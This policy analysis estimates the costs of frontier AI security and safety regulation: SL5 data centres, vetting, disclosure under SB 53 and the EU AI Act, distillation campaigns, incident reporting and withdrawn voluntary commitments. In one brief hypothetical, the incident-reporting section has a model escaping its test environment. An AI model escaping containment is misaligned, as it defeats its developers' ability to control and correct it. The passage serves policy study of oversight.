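The standard lets each developer set the limit. A company could reduce the trade-off by sending out final answers without the model's intermediate reasoning, or by moving work that uses a lot of data into the enclave. Larger models are safer because they take longer to copy. Copying 10 terabytes would take five times as long as copying 2, although a thief who compressed the weights would need less time. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others expected them to damage it severely without stopping anyone.

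Staff would fall into five tiers of vetting. Only people in the top tier could enter a red zone without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Read literally, this means every researcher on the network would need either top-tier vetting or an escort. The company would repeat the top tier's background checks every 13 months. Private employers can check only the records the law lets them see. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a top intelligence service, so developers might need the government's help with vetting.

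Secure chips may take the longest to obtain. They would have to encrypt everything that passes between them, deny access even to the computer that hosts them, and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers did not claim to protect against physical attacks. Chipmakers have to design these features in before they finalise a chip, which takes years, so a developer that starts late can't catch up by spending more.

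For the most critical software components, engineers would use *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a component does what its specification requires. The developer would hold training data from outside in a staging area and screen it for hidden attacks, but nobody yet knows how to screen data reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field most needs. For importance, the leaders put hardware protection of models in use fourth, a tamper-proof module for weights eighth and formal verification ninth. For cost-effectiveness, the top three were a library of guidance, specifications for red-teaming and plans for responding to incidents. All three are documents, which are cheap to produce but wouldn't stop the SL5 attacker by themselves. (Some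 of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, as they disclose.)

### Running a finished model is easier

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, presents a design for SL5 facilities that developers or governments could build today with proven technologies.

The new design is for *inference*, which means running a model after training. It divides the facility into strictly separate parts. Data move between these parts through diodes, which physically allow traffic in one direction only, and under rules that engineers have formally verified.

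RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, after detailed design and prototyping. Fixed software would suit a government department that queries a finished model. AI researchers change their software every day, so the design leaves most of the difficulty of securing a laboratory unsolved.

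### The price of the buildings

Public estimates of the cost are rough. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that the government build and own full-scale SL5 facilities and run them with private partners. It expects this to take "tens of billions in funding" but gives no breakdown.

Fifty billion dollars would be a modest addition to what the industry already spends. It is 7% of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned in capital spending for 2026, much of it for data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over five years, it is $10 billion a year, close to the $11.9 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on research computing in early 2026. A facility at this price would therefore be about the right size for one leading developer's research.

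Most of the $50 billion would pay for things that the developer would buy anyway, chips above all. The marginal cost of security is the premium for building in this way, and the SL5 standard puts no figure on it. For illustration, suppose that a third of the price goes on the building, power and cooling, and that shielding, guards' posts and separate systems raise that third by half:

$50 billion × ⅓ × ½ ≈ $8.3 billion

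Spread over five years, that is $1.7 billion a year, which is 14% of Anthropic's spending on research computing and about 21 times the high estimate for a year of testing and audits. Even if the premium were a quarter as large, construction would cost a developer far more than all its testing and paperwork.

In his 2024 talk, the director of Palisade Research gave a higher guess for the cost of SL5, about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said this estimate was not well calibrated. Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 imply a budget of about $34 billion a year, a third of which would be $11 billion. But developers' budgets were much smaller in 2024, so if the cost of SL5 is closer to a fixed sum, its share of the budget has fallen since.

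The American government already has some experience with such buildings. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee plans a computing facility of about 329,000 square feet that will follow the same construction standard as a red zone. That standard covers only part of SL5, but it is the part that would be hardest for a developer to add later. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security is simpler and cheaper when companies include it from the start, and that sometimes it can't be added afterwards. Many of the data centres now under construction will therefore be expensive or impossible to secure if their owners wait until construction is finished.

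### The cost in researchers' time

Brundage thinks the direct costs matter less than the loss of speed. If a company lets fewer people use the weights, some of those who lose access can no longer contribute as much. If it keeps research teams from knowing about each other's work, fewer people look at each problem. Researchers annoyed by the restrictions may leave for a competitor. Requiring a government clearance would exclude the many non-citizens American developers depend on, which could destroy the advantage the security was meant to protect.

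Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who conclude from this that strong security isn't worth the effort. He writes that a company could not accept a slowdown of, say, 50%, because its closest competitors are only a few months behind. The 50% is an example, which he did not measure. He adds that most individual measures would slow a company far less, and that the danger is in adopting all of them at once.

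People who want SL5 accept much of this argument. Thiergart said that government clearances are too slow for the industry, that separating information into compartments in the usual way would reduce productivity too much, and that engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity than lower levels. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity, including limits on how many people should have access to the weights, which some wanted to set at a few tens at most.

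In reply, Brundage proposes concentrating on the weights and giving up on keeping most research ideas secret, because an employee can carry an idea out in his head. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* similarly notes that ideas, unlike weights, can't be isolated in a single file. Brundage points out that almost nobody who uses a model needs direct access to its weights, even among the developer's own researchers, because they can send requests through an interface that never gives them the file. Companies that issue the internet's security certificates do something similar with secret keys that would be worth billions to a thief, while billions of people use the system every day. Governments could also reduce each company's costs by paying for shared research and tools.

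The strength of this reply depends on how much of the work security measures affect. If a fifth of a developer's research needed direct access to the weights, and that fifth took 50% longer in an enclave, the research as a whole would take 10% longer. Its speed would fall to 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%, of what it was before. If all the research took 50% longer, its speed would fall to 67%.

The Task Force's standard goes well beyond Brundage's fifth because it is also meant to protect research ideas and prevent sabotage. It requires all work on the protected models to take place inside the isolated network, though outside the enclaves researchers may try out unreviewed code in confined environments. A developer that wanted only to protect its weights could reasonably adopt less of the standard.

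### Building early and activating later

Both the Task Force and IFP want to postpone the loss of speed. A developer would prepare the buildings, chips and vetted staff now, but work normally until it had a model worth a top-priority attack. The standard is meant to let a developer activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. *Lisa Thiergart*, a staff profile from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a target of one to three months.

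Delaying SL5 until it is needed could save a lot of time. If SL5 slowed research by 20% and a developer needed it only in the last of three years, activating it for that year alone would set research back 2.4 months, compared with 7.2 months if it were active for all three. SL5 may also be less disruptive later, because the standard is meant for a developer close to automating its own research. At that point, a model's value would come increasingly from work inside the company and less from serving customers over the internet.

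IFP argues that preparing this option does not in itself slow AI progress. That seems right for research, but the developer pays the construction premium whether or not it ever uses the security. IFP would start with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need protection. MATS, a research training programme, says that Thiergart's group is already prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

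The plan is weak because someone has to decide when to switch, and a developer under competitive pressure has a strong incentive to decide that its current model isn't dangerous enough yet. The weights also stay exposed during the switch. If the chance of theft is 25% a year, a six-month switch carries a risk of about 13%. RAND notes that most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, so an intruder may have copied the weights before the developer disconnects anything.

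### When a slowdown is worth it

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the months and money needed to train it. According to RAND, running the stolen model takes only computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. States do steal on this scale. The Palisade director gave the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property, and China stole many of the plans and built a similar aircraft.

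So a security rule that slows American research can still protect the lead. In expected months, it breaks even over one year when

12*s* = (*p* − *q*) × *f* × *L*

where *s* is the share of research speed lost to security, *p* is the yearly chance of theft without the rule, *q* is the chance with it, *f* is the fraction of the lead that a theft erases, and *L* is the lead in months. The table shows how far the rule would have to reduce the yearly chance of theft, in percentage points, to justify a given slowdown. It uses leads of 6 and 12 months, the two ends of Amodei's range.

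| Slowdown | Progress lost in a year | 6-month lead, theft erases all | 12-month lead, theft erases all | 6-month lead, theft erases half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 months | 2 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 10 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 20 points | 10 points | 40 points |
| 25% | 3 months | 50 points | 25 points | 100 points |
| 50% | 6 months | 100 points | 50 points | Never worth it |

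With a 6-month lead, reducing the yearly risk of theft from 25% to 5% would justify a slowdown of up to 10%. Those probabilities are invented, and any real estimates would be guesses, because states rarely reveal what they have stolen. Still, the table shows that no plausible risk could justify a 50% slowdown, which would lose as much time in a year as a theft that erased the whole lead. A 1% slowdown would be worth accepting even if theft were fairly unlikely.

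If a lead lost to theft is never regained, security is harder to justify over a longer period, because the lead can be lost only once but the slowdown adds up every year. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft would be 58% without the rule and 14% with it. Multiplying the 44-point difference by 6 months and dividing by 36 months gives a break-even slowdown of 7.3%, down from 10%.

How much of the lead a theft would erase is also uncertain. The thief gets one model and not its successors, needs enough chips to run it, and might have gained some of its capabilities through distillation anyway. But a stolen model that could do AI research might help the thief overtake the developer it came from. Thiergart worries as much about sabotage as about theft, because sabotage at that stage could leave an American developer permanently behind. The formula leaves sabotage out, so it understates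 the benefit of SL5.

It also assumes that every leading American developer takes part. A thief needs only one of several similar models. If three developers each face an independent 10% chance of theft in a year, the chance that at least one loses its model is 27%, and perfect security at a single company reduces that only to 19%. A company that secured itself alone would fall behind its rivals, and a thief could still steal a model almost as good from one of them. IFP cites this competition as one reason developers underinvest in security, and it is a reason to impose any such duty on all of them at once.

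## What mandatory disclosure could reveal to rivals

A disclosure law could shrink the American lead without any theft if a Chinese company could learn from the required documents how to build a better model. This harm would not appear in any compliance budget. Its size depends on what the documents contain, who reads them, and whether a Chinese developer could learn the same things more easily elsewhere.

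### What each document contains and who sees it

The table is based on the EU's AI Act, the text of SB 53 as reproduced by AGORA, and the outline of the EU's code of practice in *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025).

| Document | Who sees it | Main contents | What a Chinese developer could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California) | The public | Risk thresholds, safeguards, security practices | How the company judges and handles danger |
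| Transparency report (California) | The public | Intended uses, summaries of risk assessments and their results | Which dangerous abilities a newly released model has |
| Summary of internal risks (California) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | If leaked, what an unreleased model can do |
| Incident report (California) | The same office, which may pass it to other officials | Date, reason, short description, whether internal use was involved | If leaked early, a weakness that the company has not repaired |
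| Safety framework and model report (EU) | The EU's AI Office | Risk assessments and safeguards | If leaked, much the same as from the Californian documents, in more detail |
| Model documentation (EU) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, size, training methods, data, computing power | If leaked, part of how to build the model |
| Training-data summary (EU) | The public | Main sources of the data | Where the data came from |

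California does not require a developer to publish how it trained a model. A system card counts as the transparency report, so a developer that already publishes detailed cards may have little to add. When legislators passed the act, they found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but did not all report consistently. Most of the new information should therefore come from the companies that used to publish least.

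A developer may also redact trade secrets. It must explain a redaction, but only as far as it can without revealing the secret. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Although METR's review was voluntary, Anthropic's heavy redactions to it suggest that a developer worried about its rivals can protect itself, but that the public can then check less.

The documents that go only to the state have further protection. Nobody can use a public-records request to obtain incident reports, summaries of internal risks or whistleblower reports, because California's public-records law does not cover them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of incidents that names no company and leaves out trade secrets. There are only five to eight large developers, so a reader who follows the news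 may guess which company had an incident, but the summary should contain little that would help anyone build a model.

Europe requires the documentation that would help a rival most. Under the AI Act, it must cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and how the developer selected and cleaned its data. The authorities that receive this documentation must keep it confidential. Companies that build the model into their own products get a shorter version, from which the developer can withhold trade secrets.

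The public gets only the training-data summary, which the Act's preamble says should be comprehensive in scope and not technically detailed. Knowing that a developer used a certain collection of websites would help a rival much less than knowing which pages it threw out, how it weighted the rest and when in training it used them.

### Which knowledge is worth most

RAND studied this kind of know-how in 2026, drawing on a workshop and interviews with twenty experts. It uses the term *algorithmic insights* for techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems more capable or cheaper, such as new architectures, better ways of cleaning data, and methods for improving a model after its initial training or running it more efficiently.

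RAND cites research showing that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The computing power used to train frontier models also grew about fivefold a year. Together, these trends multiply *effective compute*, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by about fifteen each year.

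These rates give a rough value for a leaked technique. If it saves a share *s* of the computing power needed for a given performance, and the rival's effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, the rival gains

months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ ln *g*

| Computing power saved | Gain if the rival's computing power stays the same (*g* = 3) | Gain if it grows fivefold a year (*g* = 15) |
|---|---|---|
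| 5% | 0.6 months | 0.2 months |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 25% | 3.1 months | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 3.1 months |

The calculation assumes that the rival can use the technique at once and would not soon have found it anyway. Even so, one leaked training method could shrink the lead more than years of paperwork would. A rival short of chips gains the most, because its computing power grows slowly and it has few other ways to catch up.

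RAND points out that an insight can improve every later model a company trains, whereas stolen weights provide one finished model. But an insight is of little use to a company without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The leading Chinese developers have the engineers, so they are among the companies that could gain most.

Valuable insights can also be short. According to RAND, the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A developer therefore can't assume that a document is harmless because it is brief or mostly about safety, since one careless sentence about training could help a rival more than many pages of test results.

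RAND notes that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from published benchmark scores, or from its answers and how quickly it gives them. This is a reason not to publish very detailed evaluations. But rivals can already get some of this information without mandatory disclosure, because developers advertise benchmark scores to attract customers and anyone with access to the product can measure its speed.

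Most mandatory safety documents reveal that a model has some ability or weakness, not how the developer produced it. Knowing that something is possible can still save a rival from spending months on the wrong approach. RAND cites reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reproduce. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in early 2025. OpenAI's product itself showed that the approach worked, so a safety report published on the same day would have added little.

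An announcement about an unreleased model gives rivals more warning. In August, OpenAI disclosed that Astra might reach the company's highest level of cyberattack ability. Competitors got almost four weeks' notice that this level was within reach, but did not learn how to reach it. California's law would not have required OpenAI to disclose this before the release.

### A regulator's files as a weak point

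RAND defines five *insight security levels*, based on the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for model weights. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, programmes to detect disloyal employees, and separation between parts of the company's network. Levels 4 and 5 involve isolated, shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

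At higher security levels, fewer people and computers hold the complete knowledge, but sending it to a regulator creates another copy. If a developer protected its training methods at level 4 and then filed a full description with an office at level 2, a spy would attack the office instead.

This risk matters most for the EU's model documentation, since California's filings don't have to describe training methods. An authority can reduce the risk by asking only for the details it needs, or by reading them on the developer's premises without taking a copy. METR did something similar at Anthropic.

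### Easier ways to learn the same things

Some of the most valuable insights became public because their inventors published them. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper. That same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training models on human judgments, which later helped turn language models into useful assistants. RAND estimates that a rival that had learned of this method before publication could have used it to improve every language model it trained afterward.

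Rivals can also get secrets through employees. RAND's experts thought that using spies to recruit or deceive people would be highly effective even for weak attackers. Staff can also reveal secrets by accident at conferences or parties. In January 2026, an American court convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up.

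Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is the best-documented channel to rivals in 2026. No safety report provides answers that a rival can train on directly. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

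The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger:

- more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July
- more than 23 million by Moonshot in the same months
- more than 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July

Resellers sold some developers records of other people's conversations with American models. Alibaba also used Claude directly for its research, including work on model architecture and reinforcement learning tasks.

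During its campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company that can query a new model on that scale has little need for a transparency report to learn what the model does well.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of distilling U.S. models and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say it has significantly shortened development times, but they don't estimate by how many months. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train its R1 and V3 models, although OpenAI released GPT-5 months after both had come out. The agencies may be referring to later versions of R1 and V3.

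China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* (2026).

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, points out that nobody outside Anthropic has verified its counts. Even if Anthropic overcounted tenfold, Alibaba would still have collected 15 million exchanges in three months. SCSP adds that benchmark scores cannot show how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own engineers. On SCSP's reading of one capability index, the American lead grew from about 3 points to about 9 between January and November 2025, while some of the alleged campaigns were under way. So distillation did not guarantee that China would catch up.

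A safety rule could even make distillation harder. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it has released to the general public. A rule that delayed the general release of the most capable models would keep their answers from most distillers until then. The developer would lose sales during the delay, but a rival would have to wait longer to copy the model.

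The House committee's eight findings on how China obtains American AI technology cover chipmaking machines, chips, cloud computing, shell companies, smuggling, distillation and weak enforcement. None concerns a document that a safety law required a developer to publish. This is only weak evidence that such documents are harmless, because SB 53 had been in force for a few months when the committee wrote its report, and a competitor that learned something from a system card would leave no evidence of it.

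At least one leading developer seems comfortable with California's present law, SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company, which had opposed Californian legislation in 2024, asked in August 2026 for SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and evaluation, as well as stronger cybersecurity. OpenAI would hardly have called SB 53 an "important foundation" if it thought the law exposed its main secrets, though its proposals would not necessarily make it publish more.

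### Incident reports

An incident report poses a different risk because it may describe a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed. That information would help someone trying to break into the company more than someone trying to build a rival model. It loses most of its value once the developer fixes the flaw, so timing matters more for an incident report than for a safety framework.

OpenAI's September incident shows how much the reporting deadline can matter. The company took 11 days to fix the flaws and resume training. The state laws probably would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt. If they had, OpenAI could have finished its repairs before California's 15-day deadline, but New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed eight days before training resumed.

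Developers can meet a short reporting deadline without exposing an unfixed flaw, because California lets them file a brief report and amend it later. A developer could first report that a model had escaped its test environment, then fix the flaw before explaining how the model escaped.

The state's collection of reports could still attract spies, since it would show which companies had trouble controlling their models. A government may fail to keep such a collection secure. In January 2024, an intruder broke into the online system that American chemical plants had used to submit security plans and assessments of their weaknesses to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied these documents.

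SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit reports about internal use to staff who need them and to protect those reports from intruders. It has no equally specific requirement for other incident reports. The office or the attorney general may also send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, each of which would then have a copy to protect. The sender must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

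Confidential filing and delayed publication are the usual safeguards. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. An AI regulator could likewise wait until a developer has fixed a flaw before publishing a full account of it.

Secrecy can also do harm, because other developers may have the same flaw. For example, other companies may well use the software in which OpenAI's agents found weaknesses, and they would stay exposed if a regulator kept a report of those weaknesses to itself. The regulator could avoid this by privately warning the software's maker and the other developers before publishing anything.

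## What developers already do without being told

A rule's marginal cost depends on what a developer would do without it, so the same law can be nearly free for one developer and expensive for its rival. If a company already tests its models and publishes the results, a law requiring both adds some paperwork and legal risk, and the company can no longer choose to stop.

### Law and practice compared

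The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the duties in the three state laws and in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice with the companies' own policies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table draws mainly on that comparison. "Done" means a company's own policy or regular practice covers the duty. "New" means the index records nothing comparable, except in documents written to comply with the laws.

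| Duty | Source | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | All four | Done | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Make the thresholds measurable | EU code | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Tie safeguards to the thresholds | All four | Done | Done | Done | Done | Partly |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | EU code; state laws if the framework promises it | Done | Done | Done | Done | Partly |
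| Assess the risk of large-scale manipulation | EU code | Partly | Partly | Partly | New | New |
| Have outsiders evaluate the model | EU code, with exceptions | Done | Done | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Assign responsibility for decisions about risk | All four | Done | Done | Partly | Done | Partly |
| Assess risks from internal use and summarise them for the state | State laws | Partly | Partly | Partly | Done | New |
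| Report serious incidents to the authorities by a deadline | All four | New | New | New | New | New |
| Protect employees who report dangers | California, Illinois, EU code | Done | Done | Done | Partly | Partly |
| Commission a yearly outside audit of compliance | Illinois | Partly | Done | New | New | New |

By this count, Anthropic already did seven of the eleven things and xAI did one. The table doesn't include security for model weights, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found it in eleven published company policies, compared with nine that had thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

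Reporting incidents by a deadline was new to all five companies. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. In its policy, Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to share" information with governments about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly published accounts of how criminals and spies had misused their models, but they chose what to publish and when.

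Some of the developers' policies match the laws less closely than the table suggests. OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The state laws set a far lower threshold, so OpenAI must now consider smaller disasters than its own policy requires. This may not require many new tests, since a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is relevant at either threshold.

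A published framework may also describe work that the company has not finished. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice by June, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. A law that makes a company follow its framework will cost the company more if it has not yet built what the framework describes.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed every chapter of the European code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

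### The case that codifying is nearly free

Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that it "will not require many changes" from what most AI companies were already doing. Rinehart quotes him as saying the bill would "simply ensure that no company has an economic incentive to cut corners". After reading the June 2025 text, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *RTFB* that most of the affected developers would only have to add a description of the tests they intended to run.

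Anthropic (2025) made the same case when it endorsed California's law, SB 53, writing that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". OpenAI took no public position on SB 53, but both companies endorsed the Illinois law, which goes further by requiring an annual audit.

The laws are cheap to comply with partly because legislators removed requirements that companies objected to. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that bills close to industry practice passed and the most demanding ones failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluations from their bills before the bills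 became law, and only Illinois kept an audit requirement.

Companies also changed their practices because of the laws. The institute notes that the five developers published or expanded frameworks as the compliance deadlines approached. In its April 2026 policy, Meta promises to assess the risks of using its models internally and to give the authorities a summary, which is very close to what SB 53 requires. If Meta added that promise because of the law, the table wrongly lists it as something Meta would have done anyway.

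Parts of the industry fought the laws, which is odd if the laws cost so little. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, opposed SB 53, and CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the Illinois bill. The two developers with the most complete practice in the table endorsed the Illinois bill. This fits the idea that a law costs less for companies that already comply, but a trade group represents many companies, so its position may not be Google's or Meta's own.

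The companies and their leaders have also spent more on the politics of regulation than the present laws are likely to cost them. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million. It opposes "burdensome regulation", which it says includes compulsory testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund such groups. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, about fourteen times the $1.4 million a year that a minimal compliance programme would cost. Both sides probably care more about future rules than about complying with the present ones.

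### Promises that developers withdrew

The argument that codifying voluntary commitments is free assumes that developers would have kept them anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy it had followed since 2023. The old version committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version turned that commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

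Anthropic may now also justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases because of what competitors might do. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other companies' models. If it does, it must say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than those of the other companies, and not increase the overall risk of severe harm.

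A statute that required a pause would have prevented Anthropic's change. SB 53, in force since January, did not, because it lets a developer revise even its legally binding framework as long as it publishes the change. Anthropic had also kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and put its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it wrote that the law would stop developers' commitments from being "abandoned quietly", but a developer can still abandon a commitment openly.

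Developers sometimes keep a safety practice after dropping the promise to follow it. Nine months after it withdrew the pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. A law requiring that delay would have added almost no burden, but the same law might have delayed Anthropic by the full six weeks in a year when it was about to lose its lead to a rival.

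The expected marginal cost of turning a practice into a duty is therefore

*a* + *p* × *c*

where *a* is the cost of the added paperwork and legal risk, *c* is the cost of the practice, and *p* is the chance that the developer would have dropped it. If there is an 80% chance that a developer would make a six-week pause anyway, requiring it costs an expected 1.2 weeks. If competition reduces that chance to 20%, the expected cost is 4.8 weeks.

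The cost also grows over time. Suppose that a law, stricter than SB 53, made a developer keep up the kind of testing programme that leading companies now choose to run, which costs about $14 million a year. Without the law, there is a one-in-five chance each year that the developer cuts back to the $1.4 million minimum and stays there. In the first year, the law costs an expected

0.2 × $12.6 million ≈ $2.5 million

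before paperwork. By the third year, the chance that the developer would have cut back is 49%, and the expected cost is $6.1 million. That is still small for a leading developer, but the same reasoning applies to promises that cost months.

### Practices that spread in 2026

While developers weakened their promises to pause, they widened other commitments. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Meta's now covers loss of control. Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, much as the Illinois law will require from 2028. METR has already reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, so at least some outside scrutiny has taken place.

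Government testing has also spread. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April, the White House briefly considered requiring a federal review before release. According to CSIS, the order the White House issued in June created only a voluntary scheme. But by then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had. A law requiring such access would now change less than it would have a year earlier, as long as the companies keep to their agreements.

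Pausing alone has not become normal practice. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they would support an option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All of them made this conditional on other leading developers, including those in China, also stopping under terms that everyone could verify, and none promised to go first. A law that imposed a long pause on American companies alone would therefore delay them by nearly its full length.

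### What a duty costs when practice stays the same

A company that changes nothing about how it tests or secures its models still risks a fine. In the American states that risk is small. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. European fines are large enough to matter even if very unlikely, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €600 million has an expected cost of €600,000.

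Because a broken promise can now lead to a fine, lawyers have more say over what a company promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law and the European code, lets safety staff propose changes but has the legal department oversee updates and help determine which are needed. Material changes also go before a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

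Legal risk also encourages companies to promise less than they do. The institute rates OpenAI's outside testing as strong, yet the company's legal framework says only that it "may" seek the views of outside experts. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic divides its documents in the same way, and its compliance framework mainly covers models it releases to customers.

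A company that keeps its legal document narrow can comply more easily, because it can change its other practices without breaking a legal commitment. But the law then requires less of the safety work the company does now. The company may have good reasons to be cautious about what it commits to, since it can't know which tests will still make sense in a year. Outsiders need both documents to judge its safety work, because the binding one omits some of what the company does and the voluntary one includes work it could legally stop.

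A legal commitment may also keep a company running outdated tests. OpenAI promises to review its legal framework at least once every twelve months. At the recent pace, the tasks models can complete would become eight times as long in that time. State law allows a developer to update its framework sooner, so the delay would come from the company's own approvals. Under the European code, a company can also be stuck with outdated rules that only officials can change. Brundage recommended updating the code every quarter and allowing companies to follow the previous version for up to three months. He also wanted a presumption in favour of deleting rules, because he expected them to grow more detailed.

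Brundage also worried about duplicated paperwork. Companies' system cards already include much of the information needed under the code, and rewriting it in a slightly different form would take time away from safety work. He thought this could give safety a bad reputation inside companies. OpenAI has avoided some of the duplication by using one framework and the same kind of model report for both California and the EU.

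### Binding the companies that do less

Careful developers have a reason to accept safety rules. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, companies with increasingly powerful models could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety work to compete. If one developer spends two weeks on tests that its rival skips, it releases its model two weeks later than it could have. A rule that makes both run the tests removes that disadvantage. Since the careful developer already runs them, the rule adds only paperwork and legal risk for it.

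The effect on the American lead over China depends on whether the developer that skipped tests also has the best American model. If it does, the rule delays that model, and shortens the lead, by up to two weeks. If the developer is behind other American companies, the lead doesn't change.

SB 53 would not fully equalise the burden, because it lets each developer choose its own tests. Mowshowitz made a similar point about the RAISE bill, joking that a company could publish a plan saying that it doesn't run tests and is sure everything will be fine. The public would at least see the plan, and the attorney general might sue. xAI's August 2025 framework is a milder example. In it, xAI says that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, but doesn't clearly say who decides. A law that makes developers follow their own frameworks therefore requires much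 less of xAI than of Anthropic.

Voluntary promises have been even less reliable at getting every developer to comply. Seven of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in May 2024, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Two years later, the five American companies among them had each published one, but Mistral in France and Z.ai in China had not.

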